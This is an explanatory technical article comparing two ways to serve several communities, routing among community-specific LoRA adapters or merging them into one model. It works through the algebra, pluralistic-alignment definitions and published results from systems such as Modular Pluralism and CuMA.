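# Routing among community-specific AI modules versus merging them into one shared model

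## What the two designs are

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers can train an existing model further on material from one community, such as a country, a faith or a political movement, to bring its answers closer to that community's views. A developer who does this for several communities can serve them with either of two designs. Routing keeps each community's weight changes in a separate module and selects among the modules for each user or question. Merging combines the changes into one shared model that everyone uses.

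Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports that in surveys from the first half of 2025, 83% of adults in Indonesia called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, compared with 7% in Sweden. Suppose a developer has tuned one module on Indonesian material and another on Swedish material, and a user in each country asks only whether drinking is wrong. With separate modules, each question goes through the module for that user's country, and the two users can get opposite answers. With a shared model, both questions go through the same weights, so both users get the same answer, apart from some random variation in wording. That answer might be a hedge, or it might be the view of whichever community had more weight when the developer combined the two modules' adjustments. A user who adds "I live in Jakarta" may still get a different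 answer, because the text of the prompt affects any language model's output.

Members of a community disagree with each other under either design. About one Indonesian adult in six did not call drinking alcohol unacceptable, and an Indonesian module serves those people too. How the developer defines the communities also matters. Pew Research Center found that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia see abortion as morally wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel, so a module for Muslims would differ from one for Indonesians.

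### How a module changes a model

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model a little more, on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each community ends up with its own full-size copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a much lighter method, low-rank adaptation, which most systems in this field now build on.

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. At each layer the model multiplies its internal representation of the text, a vector x, by such a matrix W₀ to get W₀x. Hu and colleagues leave W₀ frozen and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

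W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k, so the update can change the output in only r independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task needs only a few such directions. They set B to zero at the start, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins.

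A pair of matrices of rank r has r × (d + k) weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses typical values of 4,096 for both dimensions and 8 for the rank, which give 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trained weights. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, which is 256 times as many. A complete LoRA adapter consists of such pairs for many of the model's matrices.

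Because BA is simply added to W₀, a developer can compute W₀ + BA once, store the result and run it like any other model. The developer can later subtract BA and add another community's B′A′. The developer can therefore decide at deployment whether to keep an adapter as a separate module, and can reverse that decision as long as someone has kept a copy of B and A.

A community module can be an adapter on the main model or a separate model. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), each community has its own small language model, which passes comments to a larger one. But the algebra is simplest for adapters, and they show most clearly how the two designs relate.

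### Selecting among modules

The simplest selector is a fixed switch that chooses the module by the user's account or region, regardless of the question. *MoLoRA* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) describes servers that pick an adapter this way, using request metadata such as the customer's identity. The rule is easy to write down and check, but it is blunt, since an Indonesian user gets the Indonesian module even when asking for help with a spreadsheet.

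A router is a component, usually a small neural network, that computes which module to use. It may run once per request, taking the question as input and scoring every module. The module with the highest score then generates the whole reply. The developer chooses the router's inputs. The router in *CUMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes in a demographic profile of the user along with the text, so the same question can lead to different modules for different users.

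Using one module per request is awkward when a request concerns two communities, as when a Swedish host asks what to serve an Indonesian colleague. Shah and Wagle describe the same problem with skills instead of values. A request for Python code that solves a differential equation needs both a programming adapter and a mathematics adapter, but a router that picks one adapter for the whole request has to leave the other out. Shah and Wagle therefore route each token separately.

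Routing by token comes from the mixture of experts, an older architecture that *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) traces to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991. Such a model contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that activates a few of them for each token. Recent systems use LoRA adapters as the experts. In an ordinary mixture of experts, developers train all the experts together, and an expert need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) covers systems in which independent contributors train the experts separately and a router joins them afterwards. Only separate training guarantees that a module holds material from a single community.

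A router can also blend modules instead of picking one. In Shah and Wagle's version it keeps the few highest scores and turns them into positive weights that add up to one. With two adapters and scores of 2 and 1, the standard formula (the softmax) gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Writing g₁ and g₂ for these weights, the layer then computes

h = W₀x + g₁B₁A₁x + g₂B₂A₂x

The formula also covers a fixed switch or a router that picks a single module, since each sets one weight to 1 and the rest to 0.

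### Folding modules into one model

Folding, the route to a single shared model, can happen in the weights, in the outputs or in the data.

In merging, the developer combines the weights of separately tuned models or adapters into one fixed set, in the simplest case by a weighted average. More elaborate methods first discard small changes to the weights or resolve conflicts between positive and negative changes. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why it helps if the models started from the same base. Two networks trained from scratch can store the same ability in differently ordered units, so an average would mix unrelated numbers. Models tuned from one base keep its ordering, and their weights stay close together. The paper cites a bound under which the averaged model's training error, or loss, exceeds the mean of the two original losses by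 at most a term that grows with the squared distance between the two sets of weights.

The bound guarantees less than it appears to when communities have opposed values. It assumes one measure of error for both models, but two communities that want opposite answers each have their own measure. Judged by Swedish preferences, the Indonesian model has a high error. Even if the merge goes as smoothly as possible, the bound then guarantees Swedish users only an error near the midpoint between those of a good model and a bad one.

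Distillation trains a student model to match the outputs of one or more teacher models, which are the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. In the form that Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns from a fixed set of outputs. In the newer on-policy form, the student writes its own text and a teacher scores every token. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), this reduces the mismatch between the text a student sees in training and the text it produces in use. Distillation can also use a router to assign prompts to teachers during training only. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a set-up with twelve teachers, specialised by domain of skill rather than by community, in which each training prompt goes to exactly one teacher. The resulting student is a single model that doesn't route between teachers.

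In joint training, the developer pools every community's examples and tunes one set of weights on them, without creating separate modules. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this data mixing and points out that its main inconvenience is having to train again on the enlarged pool whenever anything new is added. Each community's share of the pool affects its influence on the model, as the averaging weights do in a merge. If Indonesian examples outnumber Swedish ones ten to one, the error on Indonesian examples dominates the training unless the developer corrects for it.

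### Where the two designs meet

Selecting and merging look like opposites, but for adapters they are settings of the same formula. Suppose that the weights g₁ and g₂ in the mixture never change, whoever is asking and whatever the question. The developer can then add both adapters to the base once and for all:

W = W₀ + g₁B₁A₁ + g₂B₂A₂

This is one matrix of the same size as W₀, and it gives exactly the same outputs as the mixture, so a weighted mixture with constant weights is a merged model. *FURINA* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, in which the weights change with every input. No single matrix is then right for all inputs, so the developer has to keep the router and the adapters running. If every adapter has the same constant weight, the mixture reduces to one ordinary LoRA adapter. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*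 (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) describes this relationship as "Routing generalizes merging".

So the designs differ in what the weights on the modules depend on.

| Method | Weights on the modules | What sets them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed switch | 1 for one module, 0 for the others | The user's account or region |
| Router per request | Usually 1 for one module, 0 for the others | The question, sometimes with the user's profile |
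| Router per token | Fractions, often 0 for most modules | Each token in its context, sometimes with the profile |
| Merging | Fixed fractions | The developer, once, before release |

The fixed switch is closer to merging than its place in the table suggests. Its weights on the modules are constant for any one user, so an Indonesian user in effect has a finished model, W₀ + B₁A₁, that serves only Indonesia. Distillation and joint training have no row because they leave no module weights to inspect. They also produce one fixed set of parameters, but those parameters are learned in training, and in general no weighted sum of the communities' adapters would reproduce them.

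The equivalence holds only if the developer averages the products BA. Many methods average the B matrices and the A matrices separately and multiply afterwards, which gives a different model. With two adapters and equal weights, the separate averages multiply out to

¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each community's own update now has a weight of one quarter instead of one half, and there are two new cross-terms that pair one community's B with the other's A. Gupta, Shanker and Sethi (2026) call such terms "chimeric" in *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* because they don't correspond to anything a participant trained.

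Averaging the B and A matrices separately and then multiplying them generally gives a different result from averaging the products BA. For example, let B₁ be the column (1, 0) and A₁ the row (1, 0), and let B₂ be the column (0, 1) and A₂ the row (0, 1). The average of the products has ½ in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, while the product of the averages has ¼ in all four entries. Separate averaging can fail even when two communities' updates are identical. If B₂ = −B₁ and A₂ = −A₁, the minus signs cancel in the product, so the updates are the same, but both averages are zero and the merged adapter does nothing.

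Averaging the products has its own drawback. Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024), in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, note that the exact average of k adapters of rank r can have a rank as high as k × r, so it no longer fits into one adapter of the original size. That hardly matters to a developer who adds the result to the base model, but it does to one who wants to keep training a small adapter. Lotfi and colleagues average A and B separately, while Prabhakar and colleagues compare the two methods and favour combining the products. Both methods are called merging, so two experiments on "merging" may have tested different models.

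### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer who wants a system to do justice to several communities could mean different things by that. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism, and each leads to a different answer to the alcohol question.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A system is pluralistic in this sense if its reply to a question includes all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A reply about alcohol, for example, would include both the religious prohibition and the view that drinking is a private matter. However, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

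Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer faithfully from a requested perspective, such as a culture, a value or a school of thought. If a user asks for a view typical of Indonesia, the system gives that view instead of its default. Somebody has to decide which perspectives users can request. Defining a perspective too broadly also encourages stereotypes and hides the minority of Indonesians who don't hold the typical view.

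Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. A system matched to Indonesia would call drinking unacceptable in about 83 replies out of 100, and a system matched to Sweden in about 7. Sorensen and colleagues see two difficulties with this approach. A general-purpose model has no obvious reference population, and a matched model would express harmful opinions as often as people in its population hold them.

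A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. An Indonesian module that tells every user that drinking is wrong is faithful to the majority view, but its distribution of answers is off by 17 points. A merged model that always lists both positions may do well on the Overton definition but be unable to speak from either position. All three definitions concern a system's output, and neither design by itself guarantees that a system will meet any of them.

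### Four criteria

Transparency is the degree to which users and auditors can find out whose adjustment shaped an answer. Yadav and colleagues call changes to separate experts more "transparent" than ordinary training, because an expert often has one specific function. How transparent routing is depends on the selector. A fixed switch leaves a readable record of which module each user was given. A router that blends adapters for each token at each layer leaves a complete record, but it consists of thousands of fractions and is almost impossible to read. The developer of a merged model can publish the averaging weights, but they are the same for every answer, so they don't show whose adjustment shaped a particular one.

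The safety floor is the minimum standard of safe behaviour that every community's version must meet. Sorensen and colleagues also want customization to stay within a system's guardrails. Sun and colleagues count safety among the tasks where the best response does not depend on who is asking. For instance, the right response to suspected methanol poisoning is the same in Jakarta and Stockholm, even if the system discusses drinking differently in each city. Cases are harder when communities disagree about whether something is a matter of safety or of values. With separate modules, there are more components that could fail to meet the standard. A shared model is a single thing to test, but any failure in it affects every community.

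The practical demands of each design are training, the memory and time the system needs to run, and the work of correcting it. If one community objects to how the system represents it, a developer with separate modules can retrain that community's adapter, and perhaps the router, while a developer who trained one model jointly has to retrain it on the pooled data.

Value homogenization is the narrowing of the values a system expresses towards one dominant or average set. *Growth First, Care Second* (2026) uses the term for models that reinforce dominant norms and marginalize other value systems. Homogenization is easy to confuse with the uniformity that a safety floor requires. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) observes that uniform answers are the goal for safety, where any deviation counts as a failure. A measure of how similar a system's answers are is therefore hard to interpret until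 someone has decided which questions the safety floor covers. Homogenization can also occur with separate modules, because every adapter starts from the same base model, whose leanings may persist on questions that a community's data did not cover.

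## A central model consulting community models: Modular Pluralism

In *Modular Pluralism*, six small community models comment on the user's question, and a larger central model writes the reply from their comments. The central model's weights don't change, so a developer can build the system around a commercial model that outsiders cannot retrain.

### How the system works

The researchers used LoRA to tune six versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights. The training text was mostly American and came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources in both news and social media, so the "communities" are political audiences. Each model learned to continue its audience's text, which isn't quite the same as learning which answers that audience would endorse.

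The central model uses the comments differently for each of the three kinds of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, its prompt contains the question, all six comments and a request to comment on the situation with their help, so it acts as a summariser. For steerable pluralism, the request names an attribute, such as a political party or a religion. The central model picks the comment that best reflects the attribute and answers with only that comment in its prompt.

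For distributional pluralism, the central model answers a multiple-choice question six times, each time with a different comment in its prompt. Each run gives a probability for every answer option, and the system averages the six distributions:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆

The weights add up to one and stand for each community's share of the population. Suppose the central model matched the survey figures on alcohol exactly, giving the answer "unacceptable" an 83% chance with an Indonesian module and a 7% chance with a Swedish one. Equal weights would make the combined chance 45%, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would make it about 75%. The researchers kept the weights equal by default, so their main results don't show how well population weights work.

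*Modular Pluralism* estimates that running six 7-billion-weight community models adds 10.4% to the computing needed for a 405-billion-weight central model. In steerable mode, it puts the increase at only 1.7%, assuming only one community model has to run. That second figure doesn't fit the method as described, because the central model needs all six comments before it can choose one. The relative overhead is also greater with a smaller central model. Together, the six community models are more than three times as large as Llama2-13B, one of the two main models in the experiments.

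### Choosing a module before or after reading the comments

The steerable mode allows a direct comparison with routing. OpinionQA pairs American survey questions with the answers of particular groups, and the system must pick the option that a named group chose most often. In the routed version, the central model receives the question and a description of each community model, then selects the community model that fits best. Only the chosen model writes a comment, and the central model uses that comment to answer.

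With an aligned ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, already trained to follow instructions) as the central model, accuracy was 53.1% without modules, 46.0% with routing and 56.4% with the full method. With Llama2-13B, the figures were 44.8%, 40.3% and 50.8%. Routing was less accurate than using no module and about ten points less accurate than the full method, even though both methods base their final answer on one comment.

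The router chooses a module before any comment is written, apparently without information about which group's view is being tested. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers added the line naming the group only for the full method and for a prompting baseline. If the question is about gun laws and the group is Republicans, a router given only the question has no basis for choosing a right-leaning module, and a left-leaning comment could move the answer away from the Republican view. The full method chooses later, when it has both the comments and the name of the group.

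The comparison therefore changes both when the choice is made and what information it is based on. The information could matter a great deal. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a dataset for aligning models with the values of different countries, calls naming the user's country in the prompt a strong baseline because it supplies part of what the test will score. But naming the group was not enough in the OpinionQA experiment, where the prompting baseline, which gave ChatGPT the group's name but no community comments, scored only 48.9%. The prompt also included an instruction to reflect diverse values, which may have conflicted with representing a single group.

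Modular Pluralism does not test a router that is given the group and picks a module before any community model writes a comment. This approach would require running one community model per question instead of six. Routers that take a demographic profile as input, like CuMA's, follow this idea.

The modules were also a poor match for many of the groups. The full method's relative gain over the strongest baseline was largest for political party, at 12.8%, compared with 8.9% on average. When asked for the view of a religious group or an income bracket, the central model still has only six political comments to choose from, so its choice depends on what it already associates with that group.

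A retest on health questions casts doubt on the advantage of choosing late. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 13,601 described situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions on topics such as vaccination, organ donation and end-of-life care. The survey questions for its steerable test come from OpinionQA, so the task is the same as in the original test but limited to health.

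| Accuracy, % | ChatGPT, general questions | ChatGPT, health questions | Llama2-13B, general questions | Llama2-13B, health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 53.1 | 54.5 | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Prompting | 48.9 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 42.0 |
| Routed to one community model | 46.0 | 48.5 | 40.3 | 38.1 |
| Comment chosen after reading all six | 56.4 | 48.7 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

On the health questions, the full method beat routing by 0.2 points with ChatGPT and 2.6 with Llama2-13B, and the plain model beat both. Perhaps comments from political news and Reddit contain little that helps predict how a group feels about topics like the cost of its health care, in which case it hardly matters when the system chooses among the community models trained on them.

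### Adding a community

Separate modules are attractive in practice mainly because a developer can add one for a group that the system represents badly. *Modular Pluralism* tests this with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion polls from many countries. It measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between the system's distribution of answers and each country's, which is zero when the two are identical.

With the six political models, the system improved most for the United States, by 25.8%, and least for Nigeria, by 9.3%. The researchers then trained one community model per continent on descriptions of cultural norms, and added either the Asian or the African one to the original six. The Asian module cut the distance for Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and the African module cut it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Alignment with unrelated countries stayed about the same, and the researchers didn't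 have to retrain the other modules or the central model.

The improvement is small, about 0.02 on a distance of 0.3, which is typical of these tests. Modules that cover a whole continent are also coarse, since India and Japan share one. Enlarging the pool by mixing the cultural models with the political ones raised ChatGPT's coverage of values from 29.0% to 37.8% but worsened results on the American OpinionQA survey.

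### One sentence of prompting against six models

The Overton mode is scored on coverage, the share of relevant values that a reply reflects. Each test situation, such as taking down the web forum 4chan, comes with a list of these values, such as free speech, and an explanation of each. A separate classifier checks whether any sentence of the reply implies the explanation, and if so, the value counts as covered. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), a language model generated the lists and people reviewed them afterwards. A high score therefore means that the reply agrees with a vetted list, but it doesn't show that any community would recognise itself in the reply.

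In the original tests, the community comments raised coverage from 17.1% to 29.4% with Llama2-13B as the central model, and from 19.3% to 36.3% with Llama2-70B. With Llama2-7B, coverage fell from 16.8% to 15.0%, which suggests that a weak summariser can fail to make use of good comments. The researchers also tried adding a one-sentence instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives. It brought no consistent improvement and often produced a stiff "on the one hand, on the other" reply.

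The result was the reverse in health. Shetty and colleagues tested eight aligned models on 1,649 situations, and adding the same sentence requesting diversity to the prompt beat consulting the six community models for all eight. With Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, prompting covered 40.6% of the values and the modular method covered 22.2%. Gemma-7B covered 38.6% with neither.

One reason the paper gives is that the community models' comments had gaps. For the situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", the modular reply left out personal autonomy and religious belief because none of the community models had raised them. A reply about taking narcotics for severe pain also missed the objections of some religions and cultures.

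Part of the gap is also an artefact of the measure. The classifier works sentence by sentence, so a longer reply has more chances to match a value. Gemma-7B wrote 17.9 sentences on average when prompted for diversity and 9.0 as a summariser, and a summary often packs several arguments into one sentence. GPT-4 also favoured prompting when used as a judge, while human judges were somewhat more favourable to the modular method.

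Summarising itself seems to lose a lot. The community models' raw comments covered 47.8% of the values, but the aligned central models' summaries covered between 14.8% and 25.1%. This comparison favours the comments, since six comments contain many more sentences than one reply. Still, if most of the values the classifier found were really in the comments, the central models left out many of them. Shetty and colleagues also attribute the loss to the central model's tendency to favour comments according to their position in the prompt.

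Attempts to improve coverage had little success. Replacing the political modules with cultural ones raised coverage from 15.2% to 17.6% with Llama2-7B and made almost no difference with Gemma-7B. Using a version of Llama2-7B tuned for mental health as the central model lowered the modular method's coverage to 12.0%.

The modular method did better in distributional mode. On moral dilemmas in health, it about halved aligned Llama2-7B's distance from the target distribution, from 0.412 to 0.209, while prompting reduced it only to 0.383. With ChatGPT, prompting did slightly better, with a distance of 0.193 compared with 0.214 for the modular method.

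Part of this advantage may come from averaging rather than from the communities. Aligned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, and averaging six runs spreads it out. The target for an ambiguous dilemma is an even split, so almost any spreading helps. But *Modular Pluralism* has some evidence that spreading isn't the whole explanation. With the unaligned model that the researchers paired with ChatGPT, the method left the spread of answers on OpinionQA about the same, yet it still cut the distance on the global polls from 0.360 to 0.274.

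### Roles and steered values in place of trained modules

Shetty and colleagues tested whether one-sentence prompts could make training the six modules unnecessary. They gave the untuned Mistral-7B different roles to play, such as a community health worker or an environmental health activist. GPT-4o picked the six most relevant roles for each situation from a pool of 60. The comments from these six roles covered 44.2% of the values, close to the 47.8% covered by the trained modules, and ten roles covered 49.4%.

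*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty et al., 2025) turned the idea into a full system called EthosAgents. For each situation, a reasoning model generates six personas, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the matter. A 7-billion-weight model then writes a comment in each persona's voice, and the central model combines the comments as before. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong et al., 2026) replaced the personas with activation steering, which adds a vector standing for a value to a model's internal representations while it writes. It picks the six most relevant of 31 values and generates one steered comment for each.

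Neither follow-up lists the one-sentence prompt among its health baselines. The table puts it back, using the figures from the original health test.

| Coverage of values in health, % | Plain model | One-sentence prompt | Community models | Invented personas | Steered values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
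| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

The personas beat the community models in all seven rows but lose to the single sentence in four. Their lead with Qwen2.5-14B is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 25.5% for what looks like the same set-up. Steered values beat the single sentence in every row, but by only two or three points with Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama2-13B and ChatGPT.

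Outside health, Zhong and colleagues reran the original method on its own test situations with Llama2-13B. They measured 22.2% coverage for the community models, well below the 29.4% in the original paper, and 30.0% for their own personas.

Coverage doesn't show whether invented roles are a fair substitute for community modules. The model generates a persona called "Public Health Steward" from what it has already learned about such people, and no health official supplies any of the text. Zheng and colleagues warn that personas prompted from one model may repeat its biases and underrepresent less dominant views. Their system has a related weakness, since a classifier selects the relevant values. In the Overton tests, it put harmfulness among the top six for 66% of situations and Ubuntu, a Southern African ethic of community, for under 1%. Ubuntu may have little to add to most of these situations,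 but a community that holds it has no way to object to the classifier's selections.

### The method with newer models

Most of the results so far come from central models released in 2024 or earlier. Fu and colleagues rebuilt the system with Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, as the central model and the same kind of Mistral-7B community models. They scored replies by how strongly they implied a set of reference perspectives, on a scale up to 100.

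The modular system scored 39.2, the same as GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model that was simply asked for several perspectives. Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 with the same request. The main results don't include Qwen3-14B prompted without community models, so it's unclear how much the modules contributed to the small central model's tie with GPT-5.4. The modular prompt also asked for a different perspective in every sentence, which suits a test that counts perspectives.

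A single model, Qwen3-8B, did better than either, reaching 47.2. Fu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for covering the reference perspectives and for not repeating itself. It needs no community models when it runs. Longer replies don't seem to explain the result, since the modular replies averaged 784 tokens and smaller models trained the same way averaged under 350.

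However, the training and test situations came from the same dataset. On OP-Bench, a separate benchmark built from people's own written opinions, the trained model lost its lead over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, the trained model 0.428 and the modular system 0.389. So on the Overton task, a good current model with a suitable prompt does at least as well as a central model with six political modules. Neither test measured steering towards a particular community, so the result is less informative about that.

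### What a reader can trace

Community comments are ordinary text, so an auditor can read exactly what each module contributed. This is an advantage over adapters mixed inside the network, where the record consists of numerical weights. The mode determines how much of the comments' content appears in the final answer.

In distributional mode, a developer can publish the six weights and the six distributions so that anyone can calculate how much each module changed the result. But each distribution is the central model's reaction to a comment, so it doesn't directly measure the community's opinion. In steerable mode, the system can log which comment the central model chose, but not a reliable reason for the choice.

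The community models' contributions are hardest to trace in the Overton mode, because the central model rewrites everything. *Modular Pluralism* measured them with a classifier that checked which comments implied which sentences of the reply. On average, 51.2% of the comments implied at least one sentence. The rate was higher for the social media models (57.7%) than for the news models (44.7%), with no significant difference between left and right. In the replies, 33.8% of the sentences had no source in any comment, so the central model had added them itself.

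Two published replies do not name the sources of their points. The reply about 4chan warns that closing the site could drive its users somewhere less regulated, a point that came from one community model. The reply about putting an injured animal out of its misery includes the view that all living creatures have a right to live, which the central model supplied. Seeing the community models' comments would not help a reader much in the second case, because all six accept that euthanasia can be right and their wording does not show which came from the left and which from the right.

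A developer could show users the comments next to the summary. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, proposes interfaces that present a model's perspectives as distinct voices that users can contest. Showing the comments would let users see what the summary leaves out, but it would also expose them to the unedited output of small models trained on partisan news and Reddit. *Modular Pluralism* warns that someone could plug in a module trained on hateful content, and a central model that rewrites every comment might leave such material out.

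## Adapters selected by who is asking: CuMA

In the steerable tests of *Modular Pluralism*, the router apparently chose a community model from the question alone. CuMA, the Cultural Mixture of Adapters, also gives its router a description of the user. Sun and colleagues designed it because they expect one shared set of weights to settle on an average when communities hold opposing values. They think routing based on who is asking can prevent this.

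### From a profile to two adapters

CuMA turns a user's profile, a list of attributes such as country, religion and age, into a phrase such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A small embedding model then converts the phrase into a vector e of 1,024 numbers. Phrases with related meanings get similar vectors, which should help the router handle profiles that were not in its training data.

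The base model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B in the experiments, stays frozen and has eight LoRA adapters attached. For each token, the router joins the profile vector to the hidden state h, the model's internal representation of that token, and computes a score for every adapter:

s = Wᵣ [h ⊕ e]

The symbol ⊕ means that the two vectors follow one another in a single longer vector, and Wᵣ is a matrix learned in training. The two adapters with the highest scores get softmax weights and the other six get zero, so the earlier formula for blending adapters becomes

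h′ = W₀h + g₁B₁A₁h + … + g₈B₈A₈h

Suppose the wording of a question about alcohol gives three adapters scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, and the rest lower scores. If a Swedish profile leaves these scores unchanged, the first two adapters handle the token, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If an Indonesian profile adds 1.2 to the third adapter's score, the first and third handle it, with weights of 0.45 and 0.55. If the router were a single matrix, a profile would add the same amount to an adapter's score for every token. Sun and colleagues trained a two-layer network as the router, so the profile's effect can also depend on the question.

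CuMA's developer trains all eight adapters and the router together on everyone's data, so the adapters aren't community modules in the strict sense. No adapter belongs to a country or a faith, and an Indonesian group that objected to its treatment would have no adapter of its own to correct. However, when Sun and colleagues averaged the routing weights for each of 65 countries, the countries formed clusters that resemble a well-known sociological map of values, including an African-Islamic cluster and a Confucian one.

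The router also chooses adapters differently for questions of fact and questions of value. Different demographic groups shared 76.4% of their adapters on school mathematics problems but 18.2% on values questions, which is no more than if the router had picked two adapters for each group at random. Sun and colleagues didn't measure the overlap on safety requests.

### The mean-collapse argument

Sun and colleagues give the name "mean collapse" to the failure they expect from a shared model. They picture the responses that two groups prefer as two clouds of points, with centres μ₁ and μ₂, and they assume that the distance between the clouds is large compared with the spread inside each. They then fit one bell curve (a Gaussian) to both clouds by minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the usual training objective, and it penalises a model for giving a low probability to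 responses that are common in the data. If the groups make up shares π₁ and π₂ of the data, the best centre for the curve is

μ* = π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂

This is the average of the two groups, and hardly anyone may want it. For two equal groups, each with a spread of 1 and with their centres a distance δ apart, the data are about 2 × exp(−δ²/8) times as dense at the midpoint as at either centre, or about 2% as dense when δ is 6. The fitted curve also has to widen to cover both groups, which Sun and colleagues connect with vague, noncommittal replies.

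The algebra is right, but it assumes a curve with a single peak. A language model isn't restricted in this way, because it assigns a separate probability to every possible next token. If 70% of people answer 2 on a ten-point scale and 30% answer 8, a model can put 70% of its probability on 2, 30% on 8 and nothing in between. This distribution also minimises the forward divergence. Without profiles, a model trained this way could not match each answer to the users who want it, but its training would not push it towards answering 4.

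The proof also assumes the shared model doesn't see the profile. If the profile is in the prompt, one set of weights can learn to answer 2 after one profile and 8 after another. The model may still learn this badly, because training on one group's examples can undo what it learned from the other's. Sun and colleagues call this gradient interference, and how much harm it does has to be measured in experiments.

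Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) came close to a direct test in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They trained a single LoRA adapter on the answers of 22 American groups to 3,229 survey questions, naming the group in the prompt and using the same forward divergence as the objective. On new questions, the distance between Llama-2-7B's predicted distributions of answers and the real ones fell from 0.173 with the best prompt to 0.106 with the adapter. Two samples of real respondents from the same group differ by about 0.031, so substantial error remained.

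The shared adapter did distinguish between the groups. When the prompt named the wrong education level for the group being scored, the error grew with the gap between the two levels, much as real groups with a larger education gap differ more. The untrained model showed no such pattern. Training had covered only two of the six levels, so the pattern extended to four levels the adapter had not been trained on. *Modular Pluralism* scored 0.285 on the same test, worse than the 0.178 for treating every option as equally likely, but its community models had learned from news and social media instead of surveys.

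So a shared model can avoid mean collapse. But the test by Suh and colleagues is limited evidence against CuMA, because it covered groups within one country, which may conflict less than whole cultures do, and it included no routed adapters.

Sun and colleagues' own evidence of collapse is that jointly trained LoRA models spread their probability more widely over the answer options than CuMA does. The average entropy, which measures this spread, was about 1.38 for the joint models and about 1.17 for CuMA. But entropy doesn't show which answers receive the probability. A model that spreads its probability around the middle of the scale can have the same entropy as one that divides it between the two ends, and only the first has collapsed to the mean.

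### When a router beats a blended answer

Some systems do give blended answers, whether or not training forces them to. A worked example shows how good a router has to be to improve on one. Suppose again that 70% of users want an answer of 2 and 30% want 8, and that the cost of a wrong answer is the square of its distance from the right one. The best single answer is the average:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8

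This answer costs each majority user 1.8² = 3.24 and each minority user 4.2² = 17.64. The mean cost is 7.56.

A user's loss is 0 if the router picks the right module and 6² = 36 if it picks the wrong one. If the router is right with probability p, the expected loss is 36 × (1 − p). Setting this equal to the blend's loss gives the break-even points.

| Users | Cost of the blended answer | Routing is better if the router is right more than |
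|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on average | 7.56 | 79% of the time |
| The minority | 17.64 | 51% of the time |
| The majority | 3.24 | 91% of the time |

The minority gains from even a mediocre router because the blend serves it badly, while the majority loses unless the router is very good. The distance between the two answers cancels out, so these thresholds depend only on group sizes. When the two groups are equal in size, the threshold is 75% for both.

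A real router may be more accurate for one group than for the other. If it is right for 95% of the majority but only 50% of the minority, the overall mean loss is 6.66, which is lower than the blend's. But the mean loss for minority users is 18, slightly higher than under the blend. A developer who reports only the overall figure would miss this.

The thresholds also depend on how much users value a near miss. Squared error penalizes small misses lightly, so it favors compromises. If only the right answer is useful to each user, 3.8 is useless to everyone, and any router that is sometimes right does better.

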